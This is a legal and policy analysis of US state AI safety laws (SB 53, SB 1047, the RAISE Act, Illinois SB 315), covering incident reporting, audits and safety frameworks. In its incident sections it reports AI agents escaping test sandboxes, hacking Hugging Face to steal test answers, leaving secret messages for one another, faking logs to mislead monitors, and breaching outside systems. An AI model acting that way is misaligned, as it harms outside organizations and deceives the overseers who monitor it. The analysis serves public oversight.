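SB 53 allows for future federal rules on reporting critical safety incidents. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least as strict as California's. A developer that declares it will follow the designated federal standard counts as complying with the state's reporting rules for as long as it does so. If it fails to meet the federal standard, it violates SB 53.

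The clause gives companies a small part of what OpenAI had asked for in August 2025. It covers only incident reports, so a developer that followed federal rules would still need a California framework and transparency reports. Because the clause includes federal guidance, it could make a voluntary federal standard enforceable against any company that chose to rely on it.

The clause helps answer the complaint that companies face duplicate reporting, but it would not protect SB 53 from preemption. A federal law overriding state rules on AI safety would apply whether or not California had designated it, even if it was weaker than SB 53.

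### Is disclosure safer in court than a condition on release?

Opponents have two main constitutional arguments against state laws of this kind, and disclosure does better against one than the other.

#### Burdens on interstate commerce

The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between the states. Courts read this as also limiting the states, even where Congress has passed no law, a doctrine called the dormant Commerce Clause. Under the Supreme Court's 1970 decision in *Pike v. Bruce Church*, courts can strike down a state law if its burden on interstate trade clearly exceeds its local benefits. Andreessen Horowitz argued that SB 1047's burdens were tremendous and its benefits to California almost nil. It also objected that the bill required no link to the state, so it would have covered developers who did no business there.

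The firm relied partly on *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). In that case, the Supreme Court allowed California to ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all of that pork came from other states. Most justices did support some weighing of burdens against benefits. A ban on selling a dangerous model to Californians would have been easier to defend after that decision.

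A release ban would still have been more exposed to legal challenge than a disclosure duty. A developer usually trains one model for the whole country, so a court order in California could delay it everywhere, whereas a company can use one published document in several states. The benefits differ as well. Lofgren and Eshoo observed that someone in another state could publish a modified model that California had banned, and Californians could download it. A published test result is just as useful to Californians wherever the company is based.

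New York's act, unlike SB 53, is expressly limited to models with a link to the state, which could give it an additional defense against this kind of challenge, according to MultiState. New York may need that defense more, since it bars unregistered large developers from operating there.

#### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. As Newsom's working group had advised, courts more readily uphold a duty to publish plain facts than other requirements to speak. In 2024, the federal appeals court that covers California found that reporting duties in two state laws probably violated the First Amendment. One law required social media companies to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech. The other required online services to assess, for the state, the risk that they would expose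 children to harmful material.

Parts of SB 53 resemble those laws. A company's framework must explain how it approaches catastrophic risk, and its summary of internal-use risks must assess its own dangers. California could reply that the 2024 cases concerned opinions about other people's speech, while SB 53 concerns whether a product can help someone make a weapon. That argument would be strongest when applied to test scores.

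An evaluation gate would raise less of a compelled-speech problem, because it regulates what a company may release and need not make it publish anything. But developers who publish their weights could argue that weights are a form of expression, as courts in the 1990s held for the source code of encryption software, and that a ban on release is a restraint on publication. A company that only sells access to a model on its own servers would have a weaker claim.

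Critics of both SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act also argued that the bills' conditions on release were too vague. Courts can strike down a law if people cannot tell what it forbids, but this argument would probably have failed because judges and juries routinely apply standards of reasonableness. A numerical pass mark would have avoided the objection.

Disclosure requirements are therefore probably safer against interstate commerce challenges but more vulnerable to free speech challenges. The Trump administration's December 2025 order told the Commerce Department to identify state laws that may force AI developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. That description could cover the main duties of both SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act.

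## Would the AI incidents of 2026 have to be reported?

Neither enacted law would probably have required reports of the 2026 incidents. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act make most kinds of event reportable only once someone has died or been injured, and there is no public sign that the break-ins by AI agents disclosed in 2026 injured anyone. SB 1047 covered events that raised the risk of a disaster, so it would probably have covered the best-known break-in, the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. That attack is also closer to being reportable under SB 53 than state officials have suggested, because the agents apparently deceived their own developer.

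### What counts as an incident

The enrolled text of SB 1047 required developers to report any event that "demonstrably increases the risk" of a critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. The increased risk had to come from one of four things: a model acting on its own without a user's request, the theft or escape of its weights, a critical failure of the controls around it, or unauthorized use of the model to cause a critical harm.

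The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a critical safety incident as any of four events:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or copies them out without authorization, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

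A broken wrist would satisfy the injury condition in the first and third categories, but financial loss alone would not, even if thieves used a stolen model to take $900 million. The second category requires harm on the scale the act sets for catastrophic risk. Only the fourth can require a developer to report before anyone is harmed.

The legislature added the injury condition late. According to the California State Assembly's September 2025 analysis, the final amendments narrowed some categories to incidents "that actually result in harm". They also cut the bill's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

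The New York State Senate's amending bill kept that condition and the rest of California's definition, so New York's reporting rule is stricter than California's only in its deadline.

| | SB 1047, enrolled | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm needed before a report is due | None | Death or injury for two kinds, a catastrophe for one, none for deception | Same as SB 53 |
| Exception for tests | None | Only for deception, in an evaluation designed to elicit it | Same as SB 53 |
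| Ordinary deadline | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is imminent danger to life | No separate rule | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Start of the ordinary deadline | Learning of the incident, or of facts that support a reasonable belief in it | Discovering the incident | Determining that it occurred, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief in it |
| Recipient | Attorney general | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT |
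| Public records law | No exemption for incident reports | Reports exempt | Reports exempt |

SB 53's 24-hour rule requires a developer to alert the police or another suitable authority about an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, but only if the event already qualifies as a critical safety incident. If a runaway agent locks a hospital out of its patient records overnight and nobody has been harmed yet, the developer has lost control of a model without "causing death or bodily injury". SB 53 would require a warning that night only if the agent had also deceived its developer in the way the fourth category describes.

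### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking an internal test of hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article on the San Francisco news site Mission Local, reported that the agents were trying to steal the answers to the test.

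CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes two models being tested, one of which OpenAI had not released. The duty to report doesn't depend on release, because SB 53 covers incidents with any of a developer's frontier models, including those it only uses internally.

Officials concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told an Assembly committee on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 is not meant to make "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* had reached the same conclusion in July.

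They were probably right about the first three kinds of incident. OpenAI lost control of its models, but that does not count as one of them unless it causes a death, an injury or a billion dollars in damage.

The fourth kind is harder to rule out. METR, a research nonprofit that OpenAI allowed to investigate, found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local. Faked logs mislead whoever uses them to monitor the agents, in this case OpenAI. SB 53 excuses deception only in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and this evaluation was designed to test hacking skill, not to make a model deceive its developer. Mission Local therefore overstates the exemption when it says the law covers only incidents outside an evaluation.

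The remaining condition is materially increased catastrophic risk. A cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and an escape from the developer's control are two of the three behaviors that can create such a risk under SB 53, and the agents did both. It is unclear whether a similar escape could foreseeably injure more than 50 people or cost more than $1 billion in a single incident. In his complaint, the attorney general argues that a future loss of control could put nearly any product or service that relies on a computer or an internet connection at risk. If he is right, OpenAI arguably had to report, but a court could also find that an attack on one software company to cheat on a test does not show a risk on that scale.

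In the quoted remark, Snow does not say which condition he thought was missing. He spoke before METR published its findings in late August, so he may not have known about the logs.

SB 1047 would have been easier to apply. The agents acted without a user's request, and OpenAI's controls failed. OpenAI might have replied that the attack only revealed an existing weakness and did not "increase" any risk. But the complaint alleges that a swarm of its agents also obtained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems. If so, that reply would have been weak, because agents with such access could do more damage. Senator Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He was defending his own bill while running for Congress, but the bill's text mostly supports him.

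### How far the exception for tests reaches

Developers test whether their models will deceive them by deliberately trying to provoke deception. Without an exception for these tests, developers might have to file a report with the state each time one provoked deception, which would give them a reason to run fewer.

The wording still leaves two gaps. Calder, the invented company from the earlier comparison, might test whether its model will hide a forbidden action from its supervisors. If the model does so inside the test, Calder does not have to report it. If the model then gets onto the internet and hides that too, SB 53 does not make clear whether this is still in "the context of an evaluation". A court might decide that the context ends at the boundary Calder set for the test.

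The other gap is that the developer designs the evaluation and writes down its purpose. If Calder described every safety test as also checking for deception, it could claim the exception for all of them. An investigator would have to compare the description with what the test did.

SB 1047's reporting duty had no exception for tests. Developers would not have had to report a deception test that raised no real risk, but only because the duty was limited to events that increased the risk of a critical harm.

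### Anthropic's three breaches and the Medicare portal

In July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken out of their test environments and entered the systems of three outside organizations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Nobody has publicly linked an injury to these breaches, so under the enacted laws a duty to report would depend on whether the models deceived anyone. A model does not deceive anyone by leaving through a connection its testers forgot to close, so Anthropic probably had no duty to report unless the models hid what they were doing from the company.

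Under SB 1047, whether the incidents had to be reported would have depended on which systems the models broke into. Three intrusions by models under test look like a critical failure of controls, but to be reportable, an incident also had to increase the risk of a critical harm. A breach of a water utility would probably have met that condition, but a breach of a T-shirt shop would not have.

The third case is the access in June to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal appears to be among the "foreign government databases storing sensitive health information" that the attorney general lists as targets of OpenAI's agents. Exposing medical records can seriously harm a patient, but it is not bodily injury. If an agent had altered a record and a doctor had then given the patient a drug she was allergic to, the intrusion would have been a loss of control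 that caused an injury, and the developer would have had to report it. The duty to report therefore depends on the outcome, even though the failure of control would have been the same.

SB 1047 might not have covered the portal either, because its definition of critical infrastructure covered systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect "in the state", and losing an Australian portal would be unlikely to have that effect in California. The attorney general would have had to show a greater risk of some other critical harm, such as $500 million in damage from crimes that a model commits with little human supervision.

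New York's rule was not yet in force for any of the three incidents. Once it takes effect, the analysis under California's definition will apply there too.

### When the deadline starts to run

A developer that learned the essential facts on 20 July would have had until 23 July to report under SB 1047 or New York's rule, and until 4 August under SB 53.

SB 53 does not define "discovering". A company could argue that it discovers a critical safety incident only when it concludes that the event meets the definition, which might take its lawyers a month. New York's second trigger prevents this delay by also starting the 72 hours when the company learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. New York's statute does not specify which trigger governs if they fall on different days. Presumably the earlier one does, because a company nearly always learns the facts before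 it makes a formal determination, so the second trigger would otherwise have almost no effect.

None of these deadlines starts until the company notices something. OpenAI has claimed that it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. The attorney general alleges that the company ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped, and Mission Local reports that OpenAI had detected irregular activity as early as May. New York's wording might cover warnings that an employee read and set aside, but probably not alerts that nobody opened. SB 53 requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they identify critical safety incidents, but it sets no minimum level of monitoring.

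In August, OpenAI called for a stricter rule. It wants SB 53 amended to require developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. Engadget calls this a reversal because OpenAI opposed the bill in 2024, but the bill it opposed that year was SB 1047. OpenAI's wording does not require an injury. If the legislature also used it to define what developers must report, it would cover the attack on Hugging Face and probably Anthropic's three breaches.

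### What developers have reported, and what the state has learned

By mid-November 2026, there was no public sign that any developer had filed a critical safety incident report in California, but the reports are confidential, so this is weak evidence that none had been filed. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". In February, the attorney general's office had told Fortune (2026) that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation.

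In September, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation into the Hugging Face attack, and on 16 November he sued OpenAI. The suit relies on two older laws that are not specific to AI, the Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance. Lecher (2026), in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, reports that the attorney general is seeking civil penalties and a court order requiring OpenAI to change its practices. SB 53 does not provide for such an order.

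According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI's spokesman replied that every major AI lab had identified the same problem and that the company had engaged constructively with the office.

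If the figure is right, California learned it by investigating a company that was already in the news. SB 53's incident reports would not have revealed it unless some of the 80 cases involved the kind of injury or deception the law describes. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* adds that companies have often disclosed such breakouts weeks or months later, sometimes only after independent researchers discovered them. On 16 September OpenAI published a disclosure policy under which it would lean towards openness "even when significance is uncertain". The policy goes well beyond the statute but is voluntary. It would bind the company under SB 53 if OpenAI made it part of its safety framework.

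#### What stays confidential

A report under SB 53 can be brief. The state's form must cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. The Office of Emergency Services must review reports from developers and may review those from the public, so Hugging Face could have filed one itself.

The public cannot obtain either kind of report through a records request. Before California officials share a report with other parts of the state or federal government, they must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets and security. New York has a similar exemption, but its office is allowed, not required, to weigh such risks.

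SB 1047 did not exempt incident reports from public disclosure, so a journalist could have requested one, though the attorney general might have withheld it as part of an investigation.

From January 2027, California's office must produce a yearly report with anonymized and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. New York's first report is due a year later. Anonymity will be hard to preserve with so few frontier developers, so the office might leave out nearly everything of interest. Even a count of zero would show that developers thought the law did not require them to report any of that year's incidents, despite more than 80 admitted losses of control at one company.

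### Reporting in place of a condition on release

Neither enacted law requires a company that reports an incident to suspend the model, repair the fault or warn the victim, and the reporting provisions do not let the receiving office order any of this. The pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in 2026 were voluntary. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about 60 hours, so even a developer that noticed it at once could have waited until it ended to report it and still met New York's 72-hour deadline or California's 15-day one.

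Who receives the reports matters. SB 1047 would have sent them to the attorney general, who could have asked a court for an injunction without waiting for harm, whereas SB 53 sends them to an emergency agency that can pass them on. But SB 1047's penalty required harm or an imminent threat, which a late report seldom causes, so its wider duty to report would have been harder to enforce with fines than SB 53's narrow one.

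A condition on release would not have prevented these events either. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test, and SB 1047's ban did not apply to training or "reasonable evaluation". The attorney general could have argued that a test in a leaky environment was not reasonable, or relied on the bill's separate duty to take security precautions before training. If a model does harm inside a company's own laboratory, the state may first learn of it from an incident report.

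Supporters of SB 53, such as the Reason Foundation in *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, value reports mainly as evidence for later laws. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, shares that view but adds that California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

The injury condition works against that purpose. Lawmakers could learn the most from near misses, which are more common than disasters and leave time to act, but the definition excludes most of them. An official could read short statements on all 80 of OpenAI's cases in a day or two, which weakens the usual argument that a broad definition would overwhelm a small office with trivial reports. A better objection is that a broad duty falls hardest on the companies that monitor their models well, because they find the most to report. This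 is a reason to require monitoring at the same time.

Newsom's spokeswoman told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated". That is true of some of its terms, but the Department of Technology's yearly review does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, so a legislator would probably have to initiate any change to it. In New York, DIGIT might be able to require reports of near misses by regulation, under its power to consider additional reporting requirements.

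On 4 September, Wiener and Bores, who wrote the California and New York laws, joined an Illinois legislator, Daniel Didech, in asking the leading AI companies to negotiate a pact on the pace of development, with outside parties to verify it. According to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026), their reason was that advances would probably outrun "the current speed of government action".

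## Who checks that developers follow their frameworks?

In California and New York, no outsider has to check whether a large developer follows its own safety framework. Either state's attorney general can sue a company that breaks its framework, but must first learn of the breach. SB 1047 and earlier versions of SB 53 and the RAISE Act would have required yearly independent audits. The legislatures removed that requirement from the two later bills before passing them. Illinois has since made independent audits compulsory from 2028.

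### What an SB 1047 auditor would have examined

From 1 January 2026, SB 1047 would have required every developer of a covered model to hire an outside auditor each year. The auditor would have seen unredacted documents and reported on compliance with section 22603, which contained nearly all of the developers' duties. Under the enrolled text from the California Legislature, the report had to include:

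- a detailed assessment of the steps the developer had taken to comply;
- any breaches, with recommendations for improvement;
- a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls, including whether it had appointed senior staff to ensure compliance and given them the power to do so.

The lead auditor had to sign the report. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and send it to the attorney general, who could ask for the full version.

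The auditor did not have to test any model. If Larkspur's protocol had promised that specialists would spend a month trying to bring out a model's dangerous abilities, an auditor would have looked for the contract, the dates and the recorded results, and asked whether the executive in charge could really have delayed the launch. The auditor would not have repeated the test or judged whether a month was long enough.

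The auditor could not have completely ignored the model's danger. Section 22603 also contained the duty of reasonable care and the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, so anyone certifying compliance with the whole section would have needed some view on whether the release was lawful. A cautious auditor would probably have described only how the developer reached its conclusion, and the phrase "steps to comply" supports that narrow reading.

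The bill required California's Government Operations Agency to issue binding rules for these audits by 1 January 2027, a year after the first ones were due. The agency's guidance to developers on preventing unreasonable risks would have been only advisory. The agency could not have told Larkspur which tests to run, but it might have told Larkspur's auditor what evidence to ask for. Anthropic therefore had some basis for worrying in August 2024 that the rules for auditors might bring back prescriptive standards, although the bill limited those rules to the integrity, independence, efficiency and effectiveness of the auditing process.

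### How the audits disappeared

The July 2025 version of SB 53 postponed the audit to 2030 and changed what the auditor would check. According to CalMatters' summaries, the auditor would have assessed whether a large developer had "substantially complied" with its own protocol, so minor lapses would not have counted. The auditor would have sent the attorney general a high-level summary within 30 days of finishing, and the public could not have obtained it through a records request. The 2 September version removed the audit.

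New York started from SB 1047's model. The March 2025 text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025), copied the California bill's list of required audit report contents almost word for word. Audits would have begun when the law took effect, or 90 days after a company first became a large developer. A June print from the New York State Legislature kept the audit but would have sent the redacted report to the state's homeland security division instead of the attorney general. Days later, both houses passed a version without the audit, and the 2026 amendment did not restore it.

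Both states dropped the audit requirement at about the same time as the wording that would have made an audit useful. New York's final print also removed the rule that outsiders must be able to tell whether a developer had followed its protocol, and California removed the words "in specific detail" from SB 53 three days after removing the audit. A promise of "proportionate safeguards" gives an auditor little to check compared with a promise of four weeks of testing by two outside teams.

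| | Start of yearly audits | What the auditor checks against | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, enrolled | 1 January 2026 | The developer's duties under the bill | Vetoed |
| RAISE Act, March 2025 | When the law took effect | The developer's duties under the bill | Removed before the vote |
| SB 53, July 2025 | 1 January 2030 | The developer's own protocol | Removed before the vote |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act, final texts | None | | |
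| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2028 | The act's framework requirements | Signed in July 2026 |

### What California and New York rely on instead

Without an auditor, an attorney general can learn of a breach from what the company publishes or from someone who knows what it did. Published documents expose some breaches. Marlow, the invented company with the demanding framework, promised that two outside teams would each spend four weeks trying to get past its filters. Its transparency report must summarize how far outside evaluators were involved. If Marlow reports only one team, any reader can see that it broke its promise. If it reports two teams but the second had only three days, only someone close to the work will know that the report is misleading.

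#### Which employees SB 53 protects

SB 53 protects a "covered employee", meaning one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The summaries of earlier versions referred to "an employee". Frontier developers may not use a policy or contract to stop covered employees from reporting certain information, or punish them for reporting it. Covered employees may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the authority to investigate or correct the problem, but the list does not include journalists.

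The protection applies if the employee has reasonable cause to believe one of two things. The first is that a catastrophic risk from the company's activities creates a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety. This standard is hard to meet because the act counts only risks of very large harm as catastrophic. An evaluator who thinks only that the company's test questions are too easy might not have reasonable cause to believe in such a danger.

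The second ground, that the company has violated the act, helps to enforce the frameworks. A large developer must comply with its framework, so skipping a promised test is a violation. The evaluator can report it without having to show that anyone was in danger.

Employees outside the safety teams have less protection. If a Marlow salesperson learns that the company skipped a test, California's general whistleblower law protects her when she reports it to a public body as a violation of law. SB 53's extra protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law does not cover her.

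Members of Marlow's second outside team are probably in an even weaker position because they work for someone else. SB 1047 would have counted corporate officers as employees, along with contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on critical risks. It would also have protected reports about any AI model that posed an unreasonable risk, even one too small for the rest of the bill to cover.

SB 53 requires large developers to provide an internal channel where covered employees can report anonymously. Employees who successfully sue over a violation of the whistleblower rules can recover their lawyers' fees.

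New York's amended act has no whistleblower section. The March 2025 text protected employees, contractors and unpaid advisers against retaliation, with a penalty of up to $10,000 per employee, payable to the person who suffered it. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, nonetheless urged workers on 17 September 2026 to report dangerous or potentially unlawful conduct in AI development (Gurrieri, 2026, *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity*). Her office accepts confidential complaints through a secure portal (Mondaq, *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG's Whistleblower Push*). Anyone who uses it has to rely for protection on the state's general labor law, which the act's Assembly sponsor believed already covered most such reports.

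#### New York's enforcement unit

On 17 November 2026 James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit, which will lead her office's enforcement of the RAISE Act. The unit is part of the office's Economic Justice Division and will also develop policy proposals and provide technical expertise for other investigations, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). It appears to be the first US state enforcement team devoted solely to AI, and the office was still hiring lawyers for it in late November (Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026)).

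The unit addresses one weakness of relying on attorneys general, whose offices seldom have staff who can read a safety framework critically. But it will also enforce laws on companion chatbots, digital performers in advertising, intimate images and data security, which affect far more companies and produce more complaints from the public. The RAISE Act gives the attorney general no routine access to a developer's internal records, so the unit will depend on tips, published documents and whatever DIGIT, the state office that administers the act, chooses to share.

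#### The research center at Binghamton

New York has also created a body that can test models. The New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research opened at Binghamton University on 10 November. Its funding includes $30 million from donors led by Tom Secunda, a co-founder of Bloomberg LP, and $25 million from the state university system, according to EIN Presswire's *Independent AI Research Center Coming to SUNY Binghamton*. About 80 researchers will examine whether AI systems are secure, whether people can manipulate them and whether they produce dangerous results, according to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*. They will also help DIGIT review companies' frameworks.

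CBS describes the center as a way to police technology companies, but the amended act gives it no right of access to a company's models or records. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* points out that the center can study only what companies disclose publicly. Calder, the invented company from the earlier comparison, found that novices completed 8 of 10 steps towards a biological agent with the unfiltered model and 3 with the filters on. Researchers using the released product could have checked the 3, but to check the 8 they would have needed a way around the filters or access to the unfiltered version from Calder. Calder's threshold applies to the unfiltered score, so without either, the center could not establish whether the company had classified its model correctly.

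Still, the center could expose an exaggerated claim. If Calder published a score of 3 and the center's volunteers completed 7 steps with the same product, the attorney general would have a reason to ask whether Calder's report was misleading.

### Illinois makes audits compulsory

On 6 July 2026 Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, making Illinois the third state to regulate large AI developers in this way, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The act largely follows California's and New York's laws. It requires frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports and registration, and its penalties match New York's. Its main addition is an annual compliance audit by an independent third party, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes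 as a first in the United States.

Illinois's audit duty applies to frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year. It begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies if that is later. The auditor must examine compliance with the act's framework requirements, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The framework duty also starts in 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026), so the first auditors may have only a short period of legally required compliance to examine.

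The 2028 start date was a concession by lawmakers, who postponed it from 2027, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. They also clarified who may act as an auditor, what an audit should include and how auditors must protect confidential information, in response to concerns from Senate Republicans, the state's emergency management agency, Anthropic and a group called Secure AI. Those details were reasonable to settle, since an auditor who examines a developer's security will learn secrets its competitors would want.

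Illinois's audit may also help enforce California's and New York's laws, neither of which requires such an audit. A company that operates nationwide will probably write one framework for all three states. An auditor who finds that the company broke that framework will usually have found a breach of SB 53 and the RAISE Act as well.

### California registers auditors but does not require audits

California took a different approach with two laws that Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, concerns *independent verification organizations*, private bodies that assess AI systems and models. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

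Neither law appears to require a frontier developer to hire anyone to check that it follows its framework. McNerney's office describes SB 813 as a "voluntary flexible framework" that takes effect on 1 January 2027 under the Government Operations Agency. SB 813 requires verification organizations to have suitable expertise, use credible methods and remain independent of the companies they assess. Working groups will help identify safety standards.

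An earlier version gave the state a larger role. *Sen. McNerney and Asm. Bauer-Kahan Partner on AI Safety Standards and Verification*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, announced a commission of industry experts, academics and public officials that would write voluntary standards for many industries. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of that version, minimum standards would have covered whether a system met California's legal requirements, and advanced standards whether it went substantially further. The published summaries of the signed law do not mention the commission.

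The registry could be useful in Illinois, where several of the world's richest companies will need an independent audit every year from 2028. A developer chooses and pays its own auditor, who may hesitate to criticize a valuable client. Registration gives auditors a reason to be critical, at least if the state can remove firms that approve bad work. The earlier version of SB 813 would have required the commission to write procedures for suspending or ending an auditor's registration.

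### Does an audit come close to an evaluation gate?

In an audit against a developer's own framework, the auditor judges whether the developer kept its promises, but the developer still chooses what to promise. Larkspur promised that its leadership would consider "a range of evidence", so an auditor who finds minutes of a meeting where the leadership did so would have to report that Larkspur complied. Marlow made precise promises, so it is more likely to receive a bad report. Audits could therefore encourage vague frameworks, unless auditors refuse to certify promises they cannot test.

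Calder's change of threshold would also pass an audit, because the company followed its revision procedure and published a justification in time when it raised its limit from 5 steps to 9 the day before the launch. The auditor could record the change, and a candid report might embarrass the company, but there would be no breach to report. If Calder had kept the limit at 5 and launched without its safety board's approval, the auditor should have caught the breach, but possibly months after the launch, because a yearly audit does not have to happen before a release.

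SB 1047's auditors would have checked developers against duties set by the legislature, not by the developers themselves. These duties included the ban on unreasonable risk, so a company could not have passed simply by promising little. The June 2024 version, which required an auditor's certificate before a model's release, came closest to giving auditors control over release, but the certificate did not require the model to reach any particular score.

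California's verification organizations could come closer to judging how dangerous a model is, because they assess systems and models. They could run the same biological weapons test on every developer's model and publish comparable results, which neither state's transparency reports provide. But a company can decline the assessment if it expects a bad result, and can still release the model if it gets one.

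Senator Gounardes's two pending bills would require yearly independent reviews and set minimum standards for frameworks, which may make New York the first state to combine outside checks with outside standards. If both passed, and the standards included a maximum score on a named test, a reviewer could report that a company's threshold was too lax. For that finding to stop a release, the legislature would also have to require the review before deployment and forbid deployment if the company failed it.

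## Have published frameworks held back any release?

One published framework, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, probably delayed a release in 2026, though SB 53 makes a different document binding. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra might have reached the framework's top cybersecurity level and spent several weeks strengthening its safeguards before releasing the model. The company later held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, citing its own safety standards. There is no public sign that SB 53 itself has stopped a release.

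A large developer must comply with its own framework, so a threshold it chose can be as enforceable as one set by the state, until the company rewrites it. How much that matters depends on which document contains the threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI each keep two documents, and each has publicly said which one is its framework under SB 53.

### Two documents at each company

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that it was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with California's AI safety law. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. Anthropic wrote that its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023, would remain "our voluntary safety policy".

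OpenAI made a similar split on 28 May 2026, when it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* as both its framework under SB 53 and its public summary under the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI (2026) said that the older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and includes practices that go beyond legal requirements.

A company has good reasons to keep two documents. It may want to publish an ambition without risking a fine for falling short, and a legal document has to use the law's definitions. But the split also lets the company choose which of its promises an attorney general can enforce.

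That decision may not be entirely the company's. The text of the act in AGORA defines a framework by its content, and both voluntary policies arguably fit the definition. California's attorney general could cite OpenAI's own statement that its two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices". The companies could answer that the act requires one framework and that they have identified theirs. Their argument is probably stronger, because a ruling against them would penalize developers for publishing more than the law requires.

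The ban on misleading statements is harder to avoid, because a false description of current safeguards could break the law even if it appears in a voluntary policy.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. Version 3.0, effective 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

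In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had learned a great deal about the policy's benefits and shortcomings in more than two years of experience. It wanted to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reflects this aim, with sections on risk reports, outside review of those reports and a "Frontier Safety Roadmap". An appendix covers commitments related to competitors. The company had moved from a condition on its own conduct towards disclosure, much as the two legislatures had with their bills.

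SB 53's 30-day rule probably did not apply to this change. In the text on Public.law, the rule covers only a developer's "frontier AI framework", and Anthropic had designated its compliance framework as that document two months earlier. The rule would apply only if the compliance framework had repeated the pledge, or if a court treated the voluntary policy as a frontier AI framework too.

Even then, the rule would have required very little. Anthropic announced and explained the new version on the day it took effect. Because the act calls for a justification "for that modification", an attorney general could have asked whether the company's reasons justified removing the pause in particular, but could not have objected that the reasons were bad. The company has since revised the policy four more times, most recently on 8 July, according to the changelog in a later edition.

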